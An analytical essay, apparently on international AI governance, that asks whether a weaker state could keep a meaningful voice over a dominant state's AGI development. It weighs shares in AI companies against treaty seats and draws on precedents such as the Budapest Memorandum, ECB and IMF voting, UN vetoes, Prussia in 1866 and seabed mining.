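Shares in AI companies would rise in value with the companies' profits, so they protect against being left behind better than cash does. In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under the rules of a host government (the US in the main example), and people, funds and governments around the world can buy shares. Any one foreign country might own up to about 20%. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them, or force foreigners to sell.

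Bostrom argues that property rights may be more reliable than a new institution because courts and investors have long experience with them. Wide ownership also gives wealthy and influential people, inside the US and abroad, a personal reason to oppose confiscation. A rival government that can buy a share of the profits has somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the project. This model of wide ownership could start without a treaty, and Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates it, since several companies involved in AI are already publicly traded.

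The fairness argument compares open investment with a project owned by the US government, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who live outside the US. Bostrom estimates inequality in each arrangement with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global ownership of shares, and 0.96 for a national project in which every American has an equal stake. Open investment is less unequal by this measure, but both arrangements are extremely unequal, and Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. A government or pension fund could buy shares on their behalf, if it could afford them.

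#### How much say would shares bring?

Shares usually carry votes, but they could give Arvenia money without much of a voice, because some classes of share can carry far more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose 90% of the shares are in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. Every 100 shares then carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and the single share in the third class carries about 85% of them. If Arvenia bought 5% of the company in one-vote shares, it would have about 0.4% of the votes.

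The vote numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would like both votes and profits widely spread. But the strongest shares might go to founders and other key parties, and the US could use the right to buy them as a bargaining chip. Arvenia might qualify for better shares by joining a responsible AI framework, but its influence would then again depend on terms the leading state had helped set.

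The host government could overrule shareholders by banning a product, stopping the development of more advanced models, or demanding access for its own security services. Bostrom describes this as a kind of dual veto, since both the company and the government must accept a decision. Arvenia would have only a small share of the company's veto and no part in the government's.

#### Would property rights hold?

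Some critics consider the model unfair because founders and early investors would receive an enormous windfall, even though they may have made the world more dangerous by hurrying AI along. Governments could tax the largest gains heavily, but rates close to confiscation would defeat the model's purpose. Another objection is that insiders can divert profits away from small shareholders, a familiar problem in ordinary companies.

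For Arvenia, the more serious question is whether a dominant state would respect foreign owners. American defence companies have mostly avoided expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials, and placing factories in important political districts. AGI companies might be easier targets, because they could make huge profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for unemployment. To reduce the risk, Bostrom suggests treaties, foreign holding companies, and keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. A more unusual safeguard would give several foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop if enough of them withheld approval.

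Domestic investors have less incentive to defend foreign shareholders' property rights than it seems. American shareholders would have good reason to fight a confiscation of the whole company, but they might gain from a measure that took only foreigners' shares. The US already reviews foreign investment in sensitive companies, and can cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. European governments were similarly selective when they froze the Russian central bank's reserves while continuing to protect their own citizens' savings.

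Suppose Arvenia puts its 40 into shares that stay at 40 if no state becomes dominant. If the leading state does become dominant, the shares rise to 100 when it respects foreign ownership and fall to nothing when it doesn't. If a dominant leading state respects foreign ownership with probability *s*, the shares are worth 28 + 30*s*, which is more than the cash's 34 when *s* is above 0.2. If that state is no more likely to respect shares than votes, *s* is 0.1 and the shares are worth 31. Shares therefore have wrong-way risk, but much less than the seat does, because they keep their value if no state becomes dominant.

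Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and he thinks that at present it would not be enough to make America's rivals abandon their own AI programmes. His argument is a better reason to let Arvenia buy shares than to expect those shares to protect it from a dominant state.

### Ukraine's payments and promises

Ukraine received compensation and a promise of consultation when it gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the US agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to make up for the uranium in the warheads.

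The two sides made the exchange in stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Russia also agreed to write off part of Ukraine's oil and gas debt to compensate it for shorter-range nuclear weapons that had left earlier. The US promised at least $175 million to help dismantle missiles, silos and bombers, and eventually spent more. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

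These benefits were hard to take back. Ukrainian power stations used the fuel, and Russia could not easily revive a debt it had cancelled. But the dismantling aid also made Ukraine's concession harder to reverse. Arvenia would face the same problem if the leading state paid it to scrap its chips and retrain its researchers. The payment would be a real benefit, but reopening the laboratory might then take ten years instead of three.

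In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the US promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments. A duty to consult gives a state the weakest kind of voice, and this one had no deadline, voting procedure or penalty for a government that stayed away.

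Ukraine invoked the clause when Russian forces took control of Crimea in 2014. On 4 March President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. The next day Ukraine's foreign minister met the American and British foreign ministers in Paris. Russia's foreign minister was also in the city but did not attend, and Russia annexed Crimea less than two weeks later.

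On 19 February 2022, President Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene consultations with the memorandum's guarantor states, without success, and was trying a fourth time. Russia began its full-scale invasion five days later. The consultation clause still existed, so it met the first test of survival, but it did not meet the second because Russia did not bring its decision to the other signatories.

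In a separate deal in 2010, Russia gave Ukraine a discount on gas in exchange for a longer lease on its naval base in Crimea. After Russia annexed Crimea, its prime minister argued that Ukraine owed about $11 billion for discounts it had already received. Reclaiming that money was much harder than ending the discount on later deliveries, which Russia did in April 2014.

Ukraine also depends on support that other governments must keep approving. President Zelensky estimates that it will need €115 billion from abroad in 2027. EU leaders ended a summit on 27 November 2026 without agreeing on a €45 billion loan to cover part of this (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*). Twenty-four of the 27 members supported the loan, but the financial guarantee behind it needed the support of all 27. Although these governments have already promised and paid Ukraine a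 lot, it still can't be sure of the next instalment.

#### What the case can show

Russia supplied the fuel but later ignored the duty to consult. Ukraine's loss of leverage explains this better than the claim that Russia never kept agreements. During the staged exchange, Ukraine still had warheads that Russia wanted, and could stop sending them if the fuel stopped arriving. By 2014 it had nothing similar to withhold.

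Russia also had a different president, a stronger economy and new aims in Ukraine by then, so the case can't isolate the effect of timing. It is uncertain how much power Ukraine gave up, since it would have needed time and money to gain full control of the weapons and maintain them.

One case can show that a state may deliver its payments and later ignore its promise to consult, but not how often this happens, so it gives no estimate of the 0.1 in Arvenia's example. It also doesn't test an entrenched seat, because Ukraine never had a vote that could block a Russian decision. The payments were safer than the promise, but they didn't protect Ukraine from invasion either. If Arvenia is giving up its laboratory mainly for safety, it could receive every payment in full and still make a bad bargain.

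## When have weaker states' votes held against a stronger member?

The European Central Bank (ECB), the IMF and the UN Security Council give their members votes, whereas Ukraine was promised only consultation. The rules behind those votes are hard to change, and power among the members has shifted a long way since the rules were written. Britain and France kept their Security Council vetoes as they became weaker, while China gained few extra IMF votes even though it became much stronger. The ECB is the only one of the three where smaller members outvoted a state that was already the strongest and was pulling further ahead, which is the situation Arvenia would face.

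### One vote in 23

Grieco saw monetary union as a way for Germany's partners to gain a voice in decisions that the German central bank, the Bundesbank, had been making for them. In September 2012, the ECB's Governing Council decided monetary policy by simple majority, with one vote for each of the 17 euro countries' central bank governors and each of the six Executive Board members. The Bundesbank's president therefore had one vote in 23, or about 4%, although the Bundesbank had supplied about 27% of the capital that the euro countries' central banks had paid in.

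Germany cannot change this rule alone, because every EU government must agree to a change and every member state must ratify it. The governments have changed it once, slightly in favour of the large countries, so that since 2015 the governors have taken turns to vote. With 21 countries in the euro area since January 2026, the governors from the five largest share four votes and the other 16 share 11, so the Bundesbank's president cannot vote one month in five.

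The debt crisis that began in Greece made Germany stronger relative to its partners. Investors lent to the German government at very low interest rates, while Spain's ten-year borrowing costs rose above 7% in July 2012. No rescue of a large country could work without German money. On 6 September 2012, the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) approved Outright Monetary Transactions, a plan to buy the short-term bonds of governments in trouble, with no limit set in advance. The Council hoped to end the fear that some countries would have to leave the euro, which was driving up their borrowing costs. Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president, objected that the plan came too close to printing money to finance governments, which the EU treaties forbid. ECB President Mario Draghi told reporters that one member had dissented, and the Bundesbank made clear that it was Weidmann.

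The plan went ahead, and borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell even though the ECB never bought a bond under it. This looks like a success for the smaller members by the third test of survival, whether votes change outcomes, because they got a policy that the Bundesbank would not have chosen if it still set European monetary policy alone.

Equal voting mattered less to this result than it seems. If the governors had voted in proportion to their capital, Weidmann would have had 27% of the votes and still lost. If the ECB had also required an 85% majority, he could have blocked the plan. The smaller countries benefited mainly because the Bundesbank had no veto and the decision had moved to a body that needed only a majority.

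They also probably did not outvote Germany as a state. Governors are independent of their governments, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government accepted the plan. Jörg Asmussen, the German member of the Executive Board, supported it too. The vote overruled a German institution with strong views about money, but it did not test whether the same majority could have held against a German government firmly opposed to the plan.

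### Where German power reappeared

The bond-buying plan had a condition that gave Germany a good deal of control over its use. A government could benefit only if it had a programme with the euro area's rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). ESM loans normally need unanimous approval from the euro countries' finance ministers. An emergency procedure requires only 85% of the votes, but the ESM weights votes by capital, and Germany has about 27%. The German minister also needs the German parliament's consent. Germany's central banker had lost the argument about whether the ECB could buy bonds, but the German government could still veto the loan a country needed to qualify.

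The finance ministers also meet as the Eurogroup, an informal body where formal votes matter less than money. Greece had a seat there in 2015 when it tried to renegotiate the terms of its rescue. On 27 June, after talks broke down, the other 18 ministers continued meeting without their Greek colleague. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms by 61% to 39% on 5 July, but eight days later their government accepted a new programme with terms that were at least as hard. Greece could have used its vote in the ESM to block loans to itself, but its banks were closed and it needed the loans. Germany did not get everything it wanted either. Its finance ministry had suggested that Greece leave the euro for at least five years, but France and Italy opposed this, and Greece stayed.

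Opponents of the ECB could also challenge it through Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2014 the court referred its doubts about the 2012 plan to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the plan the following year. The two courts clashed more seriously over a larger bond-buying programme that began in 2015. On 5 May 2020 the German court ruled that the ECB had not shown that it had properly weighed the programme's economic side effects, and that the EU court had been wrong to accept this. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB supplied a justification within three months. The ECB provided documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank went on buying.

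This case gives Arvenia reason for both hope and caution about domestic courts. A court can make a leading state's officials keep an international promise, but it can also order them to stop carrying out a decision the international body has properly made. Here the court's order concerned the Bundesbank, which would have bought about a quarter of the bonds.

The smaller countries' votes survived all this largely because leaving the euro would have been a poor alternative for Germany. It would probably have given Germany a stronger currency, which would have hurt its exporters. By August 2012 the rest of the euro system also owed the Bundesbank about €750 billion from payments settled between central banks, and a breakup could have made much of that sum hard to recover. German objections also shaped policy without winning a vote. In the 2015 programme, the Council had members share the risk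 of losses on only 20% of the extra purchases, which eased German worries about paying for other countries' debts.

The ECB is therefore the best evidence among these cases that a weaker state's voice can be effective against a stronger member. But the leading state in that case still needed its partners a great deal, and its advantage over them was far from decisive.

### The IMF's 85% rule

IMF members have never had equal votes. Each gets the same small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota, the sum it commits to the organisation. A country's quota should roughly reflect its place in the world economy. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), the Board of Governors usually needs 50% of the votes for a decision, but 85% on some important issues.

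The US has 16.5% of the votes, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. The other members together have 83.5%, so they cannot reach the 85% threshold without it. Lowering the threshold to 83% would end the American veto, but that would require amending the IMF's charter. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* states that an amendment needs three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the voting power, so the US can block this change too.

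This protection came partly from a later rule change. In 1978, as the American share fell towards a fifth of the votes, members raised the majority needed for a charter amendment from 80% to 85%. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how the US has protected its veto while letting its voting share fall over time, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment. A state that expects to decline relative to others can therefore give up votes and keep the power to block, if it gets the threshold raised while it is still strong enough to insist.

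China shows how far votes can lag behind economic weight. Its share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Yet *A Challenging Imperative*, by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, puts its share of IMF votes at 6.08%.

| Member | Present share of votes | Share under the IMF's formula |
|---|---|---|
| US | 16.5% | 13.99% |
| China | 6.08% | 13.84% |

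China would draw almost level with the US, and the US would lose its veto. Colodenco and colleagues regard this as a non-starter politically.

Smaller incumbents have gained from the delay too. Indonesia's economy is about twice as large as Belgium's, but the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists Indonesia's quota as 0.98% of the total and Belgium's as 1.35%. France and Britain have 4.23% each, together more than China's 6.40%. The IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent, but it can shrink the member's share by increasing other quotas. Small members rely on allies to block such an increase. Belgium could not block one alone, but Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands could together, because they have 15.9% of the quotas.

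Some of the poorest countries are also better off with the old distribution of quota shares. Colodenco and colleagues found that countries with the lowest incomes would lose shares under the formula, with sub-Saharan Africa among the regions most at risk because it has grown slowly. Weaker states' votes have held here in that a rising power has not taken them. But these countries have never had enough votes to control what the IMF does, so they have kept only a small voice.

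### Five years for one reform, and a second delay

In 2010 IMF members agreed to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries, expecting the reform to take effect in 2012. The US government had helped negotiate the reform and would keep its veto, but Congress had to approve the American part and for years would not. Lawmakers included it in a spending package in December 2015 (The Express Tribune, 2015). According to IMF records, the change to the board took effect on 26 January 2016, and members could then pay for their larger quotas. The reform made China the third-largest member by votes, after the US and Japan.

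A second reform has since been delayed. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in all quotas, worth about $320 billion (IMF, 2023). The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder* notes that this would preserve the distribution of votes, including the American veto. The increase takes effect only once members with at least 85% of the quotas consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members had done so, but they held only 72.78%. The US was not among them, and because it holds about 17.4% of the total, the threshold cannot be reached without it.

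An American spending bill that passed in early March 2026 left out the IMF quota increase, Lawder reported for Reuters. In May the IMF's board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A month before that deadline, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was still seeking Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

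The next review, the seventeenth, is supposed to address how votes are distributed. In April 2026 the IMF's steering committee, the IMFC, endorsed principles to guide it. But that review cannot finish until Congress approves the money for the previous one, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap-up* (2026). Bessent wants any later realignment to reflect countries' positions in the world economy and to use a new formula. Washington might prefer a new formula because the current one would end the American veto.

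In both cases, Congress didn't act, and the old arrangement continued without the US having to vote against anything. A veto that works through inaction takes very little effort. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June 2026 no Senate-confirmed official was representing the US at the IMF or the World Bank, only civil servants acting in their place. Arvenia's seat would be safer if the old model specification stayed in force until the required majority approved a new one than if the leading state could act whenever the board failed to agree. This would require the leading state to be willing to keep using the old specification and unable to hide a new model from the board.

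### What China did instead

China could not take votes from the incumbents, but it had enough money to lend without them. Its foreign reserves of $3.5 trillion exceed members' combined commitments to the core lending facilities of the IMF and World Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2016 it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and frustration over its voting share in the existing institutions was widely seen as one of the motives. China has 26.4% of the votes at the new bank, where the most important decisions need 75%, so it has the same kind of veto there that the US has at the IMF. The US is not a member. China and the other original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa) had already set up the New Development Bank, in which the five founders have equal shares and none has a veto.

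The new banks mostly finance development, so they compete with the World Bank more than with the IMF. If Lipscy is right about substitutes, the World Bank should adjust its votes faster in response. But its latest shareholding review ended in April 2026 without a realignment because there was too little support for issuing new shares, the Bretton Woods Project reports. The next review is due in 2030. Vestergaard and Wade attribute the deadlock partly to a rule on capital increases that lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its own share, and partly to American resistance to more votes for China and Japan's wish to stay ahead of China. A strong enough rule can apparently resist competition for a while, though one failed review doesn't refute a theory about decades of bargaining.

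That World Bank rule is close to what Arvenia would want, since even a small shareholder can use it without allies. But a rising state that can't expect more votes has more reason to take its money elsewhere. This risk would be greater for the AI board, because a leading AI state would have its own models and engineers from the start, whereas China had to build its banks after the incumbents had built theirs.

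### Britain and France after their empires

On the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. Changing this rule requires an amendment to the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the UN's members (129 of 193 today) must adopt and ratify an amendment, and all five permanent members must ratify it. Britain or France could therefore keep its veto even if the other 192 members wanted to remove it.

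No amendment to the UN Charter has removed a permanent member's veto. Britain and France still have theirs, though they have lost the large empires they held in 1945, and Japan and Germany have had larger economies than either for decades. In 2005 Japan and Germany campaigned with Brazil and India for new permanent seats, but their proposal never came to a vote in the General Assembly.

The Security Council has been enlarged only once. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, raising the total from 11 to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the US abstained. Yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by the end of August 1965, apparently because they did not want to refuse the many newly independent states that were asking for it. This pressure gave the elected members more weight in the Council but did not reduce the permanent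 members' veto power.

Britain's and France's vetoes have probably lasted partly because the same clause protects all five permanent members. If the US tried to remove France's veto, it would call its own into question. The US also loses little by tolerating the clause, since Britain and France usually agree with it on the largest questions. Arvenia's seat on the AI board would have a similar advantage if the rule protecting it also protected something the leading state valued, such as its own veto.

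#### A veto can survive better than influence

Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989, when both joined the US in blocking a resolution that condemned the American invasion of Panama. France last cast a veto alone in 1976 and Britain in 1972. As with Arvenia's voting record, this has two possible explanations. Britain and France may avoid using a privilege that looks harder to justify each year, or other members may drop proposals that the two would block.

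There is good evidence that Britain and France still have influence in the UN Security Council, but much of it does not come from the veto. They draft a large share of the Council's resolutions, a role diplomats call "penholding". Together with Lebanon, they wrote the 2011 resolution that authorised force in Libya. The Charter doesn't mention penholding, and the role depends on skilled diplomats, knowledge of particular conflicts, and other members' willingness to let them continue. Britain and France could lose these advantages even if they kept the veto. Their vetoes also failed to protect them from American pressure during the Suez crisis in 1956.

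Britain and France have kept their permanent Security Council seats despite their decline, which is reassuring for a state worried about losing a formal right. Their experience gives Arvenia much less evidence about whether such a right can restrain a newly dominant state. The US after 1991 is a better test. Voeten argued that a veto then had limited value against a country that could act alone. That was true even of Russia's veto, which had survived the collapse of the Soviet Union without any amendment to the UN Charter.

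#### How Taiwan lost a permanent seat

The most troubling precedent for an entrenched seat is China's, one of the five original permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The Charter gave it to the Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war but kept the seat and the veto for another 22 years with American support. In October 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service, the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic of China as the only legitimate representative of China and to expel the Republic of China's delegates.

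No one had amended the Charter, which still lists the "Republic of China" as a permanent member. Article 108, on amendments, didn't apply because the question was formally about who represented China. The General Assembly could decide that, and the government in Taipei had only one vote there, like every other member, and couldn't use its Security Council veto.

The government in Taipei did not control mainland China or most of its people, so few other states could lose a seat in this way. But the case is a good reason to read the rules around an entrenched seat as carefully as the rule that entrenches it. Suppose the AI board's treaty said that nobody could remove Arvenia, but let a majority decide which of two rival governments could speak for it. After a disputed election, the leading state might only have to recognise the candidate whose government would vote with it.

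### How often organisations die, stall or lose members

Famous institutions are a biased sample, because people mostly study the ones that lasted or failed spectacularly. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) tracked 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Some dissolved or reached the end of their founding treaties, and others collapsed when their members went to war. A follow-up article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identified outside shocks as a leading cause.

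The 39% is not the chance that a new AI board would fail. It is too low as a lifetime risk, because organisations that still existed in 2015 may die later. But the sample also includes many small bodies, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that major ones are dissolved at considerably lower rates, though it identified 21 that had died since 1815. An AI board with powerful members would probably count as major, but it would also face the kind of outside shock that has ended other organisations.

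An international organisation can continue to exist without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and judged about 52% of them alive and functioning. Some 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% (about 42% of those that had not died) were "zombies", which continue to operate but make little progress towards their goals. Organisations that attracted talented staff and let them work with some independence were more likely to stay active.

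This suggests that the second test of survival, whether members still bring their decisions to the body, is much harder to pass than the first. Arvenia could watch for decline by comparing the body's meetings and activities with its own past record, as Gray recommends in a 2026 policy brief. The comparison helps to separate a temporary lull from real decline. An AI board that used to meet every month and now meets twice a year might be in decline even if it had never lost a member. But this method would not detect a busy board that was discussing the wrong models.

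Members leave international organisations fairly often. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits since 1914, or between four and five a year on average. They found that exits typically have harmful consequences, are often temporary, and are often used by governments to seek changes in the organisation. In an earlier article, they doubted that withdrawals were generally linked to an organisation's death.

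The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. But the departure of a regional hegemon, the dominant state in its region, was associated with the organisation's survival. This may be partly because dominant states tend to belong to sturdy organisations that would survive most departures. Many hegemons that left came back later, often after reforms.

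Such a return counts as a good outcome in data on survival, because the organisation still exists and has its strongest member again, but it may be a defeat for the weaker members. If the leading state left the AI board and came back only after the majority needed to change the specification had fallen from eight votes to six, the data would show one temporary exit and a surviving organisation. Arvenia would still have its seat, but four members could no longer block a change, because the leading state and five others could outvote them.

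## When has a stronger state gone round bodies in which others had a vote?

A dominant state that leaves an organisation and returns on better terms still wants something from it. Prussia no longer wanted anything from the German Confederation in June 1866, and by the autumn the Confederation had disappeared, along with several of the states that had voted against Prussia. In that case a strong member clearly broke rules it had accepted. The US has more often declined to accept such rules, both for deep-seabed minerals and for AI, and its conduct is harder to interpret.

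### The vote against Prussia

In 1815, the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars joined several dozen German states in the German Confederation. Its main body, the Federal Diet, met in Frankfurt under an Austrian president. According to History of War's *Austro-Prussian/ Seven Weeks War, June-August 1866*, each of the eleven biggest members cast a vote of its own, while the lesser states had five votes between them and the free cities had one. Prussia therefore had one of the 17 votes, the same as Saxony.

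On paper, the smaller states had almost everything Arvenia could ask for. Members had promised not to make war on one another and to bring their disputes to the Diet. In 1820 they had agreed that the Confederation was permanent and that no member could leave. Changing its basic laws required a unanimous vote.

In practice, these rules worked only when Austria or Prussia had reason to support them. In 1849 and 1850 Prussia tried to build a separate union of German states under its own leadership. Austria, with Russian backing, threatened war, and Prussia gave up the union and agreed to restore the Diet. But when the Diet rejected a joint Austrian and Prussian proposal to occupy the duchy of Schleswig in January 1864, the two powers went ahead anyway.

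By 1866 Prussia had a much better outside option than in 1850. Its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, was already on friendly terms with Russia. EBSCO's *Austria and Prussia's Seven Weeks' War* describes how he secured French neutrality by hinting at territory along the Rhine. In April Italy promised, in return for Venetia, to attack Austria if war broke out within three months, which gave Prussia a reason not to wait.

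Austria and Prussia were by then quarrelling over Schleswig and Holstein, which they had taken from Denmark. Prussian troops occupied Holstein, and Austria asked the Diet to mobilise the federal army against Prussia. On 14 June the Diet agreed by nine votes to six. The Spectator reported two days later that the nine were Austria, Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover, Württemberg, Hesse-Cassel, Hesse-Darmstadt, Nassau, and a group of very small states that shared a vote.

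Prussia's representative immediately declared the Confederation dissolved. According to Chest of Books' *Germany Part 14*, he said the majority had exceeded its authority. An American diplomat's dispatch published by the US State Department also reports that Prussia called the vote illegal. A leading state that wanted to abandon Arvenia's board could likewise wait for a decision it disliked and then accuse the other members of breaking the treaty.

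### What happened to the smaller states

The next day, Prussia told Hanover, Saxony and Hesse-Cassel to take back their votes, disarm, and join a new confederation under its leadership. All three refused, and Prussian troops invaded the following day. Osborne writes in *Prussia declares war on the German states of Hanover, Saxony, and Hesse* that Saxony and Hesse-Cassel did not resist the occupation. Hanover's army won a battle at Langensalza on 27 June but soon had to surrender. Prussia defeated the main Austrian army on 3 July, and in August Austria accepted the end of the Confederation.

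| State | Its vote on 14 June | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau | Against Prussia | Prussia annexed them |
| Saxony | Against Prussia | It kept its king but had to join the new North German Confederation |
| Bavaria, Württemberg | Against Prussia | They stayed independent, paid indemnities, and signed secret military alliances with Prussia |
| The two Mecklenburgs | With Prussia | They joined the new confederation and kept their rulers |
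| Frankfurt | Shared the free cities' vote, which went to Prussia's side | Prussia annexed it |

How a state voted only partly explains what happened to it. Hanover and Hesse-Cassel lay between Prussia's eastern and western provinces, so Prussia had a strong reason to want them however they voted. Saxony survived largely because Austria insisted on it during the peace talks. Frankfurt lost its independence even though the vote it shared with other states had been cast in Prussia's favour.

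Hanover's vote did not decide the result either, because the motion would still have passed by eight to seven if any one of the nine had changed sides. Yet Hanover took the full risk of opposing Prussia in public. A vote can leave its holder worse off than having no vote if it forces the holder to take sides against a state that is about to win. The earlier estimate of Arvenia's seat left out this possibility by treating an ignored vote as worth nothing. Hanover might have faced the same choice without a Diet, because Prussia wanted its neutrality anyway.

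Prussia held 17 of the 43 votes in the council of the North German Confederation. It had held four of these in the full assembly of the old German Confederation. The other 13 had belonged to Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Holstein, Nassau and Frankfurt.

Weaker states recovered some formal protection in 1871, when the southern states joined and the confederation became the German Empire. Any 14 votes in its council could block a change to the constitution. Prussia could do this alone, but Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg also had 14 votes between them. Prussia had defeated all three a few years earlier, but it gave them a blocking vote partly because it wanted the southern states to join willingly after fighting beside it against France.

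Prussia risked more in 1866 than states do in most disputes over votes. It fought a seven-week war against an opponent that many observers expected to win, and a longer war might have brought France in. A leading AI state could bypass the board at far less risk, by training a second model. Even the risk of a major war did not make Prussia accept the result of the vote, so the case is more worrying than its age and violence might suggest.

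### Votes over the deep seabed

No country owns the seabed beyond national waters, and parts of it are rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which most states adopted in 1982 over American opposition, calls these minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts them under the International Seabed Authority. Every member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, and a Council of 36 members approves mining.

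Developing countries had won a favourable deal. The Authority would have its own mining company, and private miners would have to sell technology to it on fair terms. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. A conference would eventually review the system, and if it could not reach agreement, three-quarters of the members could change the rules for everybody.

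President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the US would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His government objected to the seabed mining rules and to other countries being able to amend them without American consent. It also thought the voting system in the Council of the International Seabed Authority gave the US too little influence. Even without the treaty, the US could license its own companies to mine in international waters under a 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It then agreed with several other industrial countries to avoid overlapping claims.

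#### The concessions of 1994

By late 1993 the Convention had enough ratifications to take effect, but almost all came from developing countries. Those countries were about to control an Authority without the money or technology to mine anything. In July 1994 governments therefore adopted a second agreement, which rewrote the seabed rules before they took effect.

The new agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, and the review conference's power to impose changes. It also divided the Council into groups for voting. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision on substance needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any group opposes it. The large consumers of minerals have four seats, so three of them can block a decision that the other 33 members support. Developing countries also form a group and can block decisions in the same way.

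One of the consumers' seats is unusually well entrenched. The 1982 text reserved it for the largest consumer of the minerals, which today would probably be China. The 1994 agreement instead offers it to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect. That state is the US, and the seat would remain open to it even if its economy were no longer the largest.

The US signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention, so the US attends the Authority only as an observer. Developing countries gave up much of what they had won without gaining the US, whose objections had mattered most. But Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within a few years, which made the Authority far more useful. Because the developing countries made their concessions before the US had ratified, Arvenia's negotiators should make any weakening of the board's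 rules take effect only once the leading state has ratified the treaty.

#### American licences

For the next 30 years the US mostly left the Authority alone, but this doesn't show that the Authority restrained it. The US gave up little by waiting, because nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, metal from land was cheaper, and investors disliked the legal uncertainty.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up seabed mining licences and permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. It also asked officials to report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits was feasible. Under such a mechanism, other countries might receive some money from American mining, but they would have no vote on whether it went ahead.

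Several companies have since applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that the agency had found an application from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. in "substantial compliance" with its requirements. By September the government was planning to start issuing permits within months, according to Edstrom (2026), in *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits*.

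The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is further ahead. NOAA has certified its American subsidiary's application to explore, a step towards the licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

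The exploration leases that the US awarded in November are a separate matter. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, but Tomassoni (2026) makes clear in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that these are American federal waters, so the Authority has no say over them.

*A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, an opinion article (James, 2026), describes the American route as a way for companies to bypass UN protections in international waters. That describes the effect fairly, but governments disagree about whether the route also breaks the law. Many hold that the rule against unilateral mining now binds every state, while the US says it never accepted such a rule.

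Small states have already lost some leverage. A private company that wants to mine under the Authority's rules needs a member state to sponsor it, and Nauru and Tonga sponsored subsidiaries of The Metals Company. Once the company had another way to get a permit, it needed those sponsors less. But the Authority still has about 170 members, including China, and its Council decides whether companies they sponsor may mine, so the weaker members still have a say over mining by everyone except the state that stayed out.

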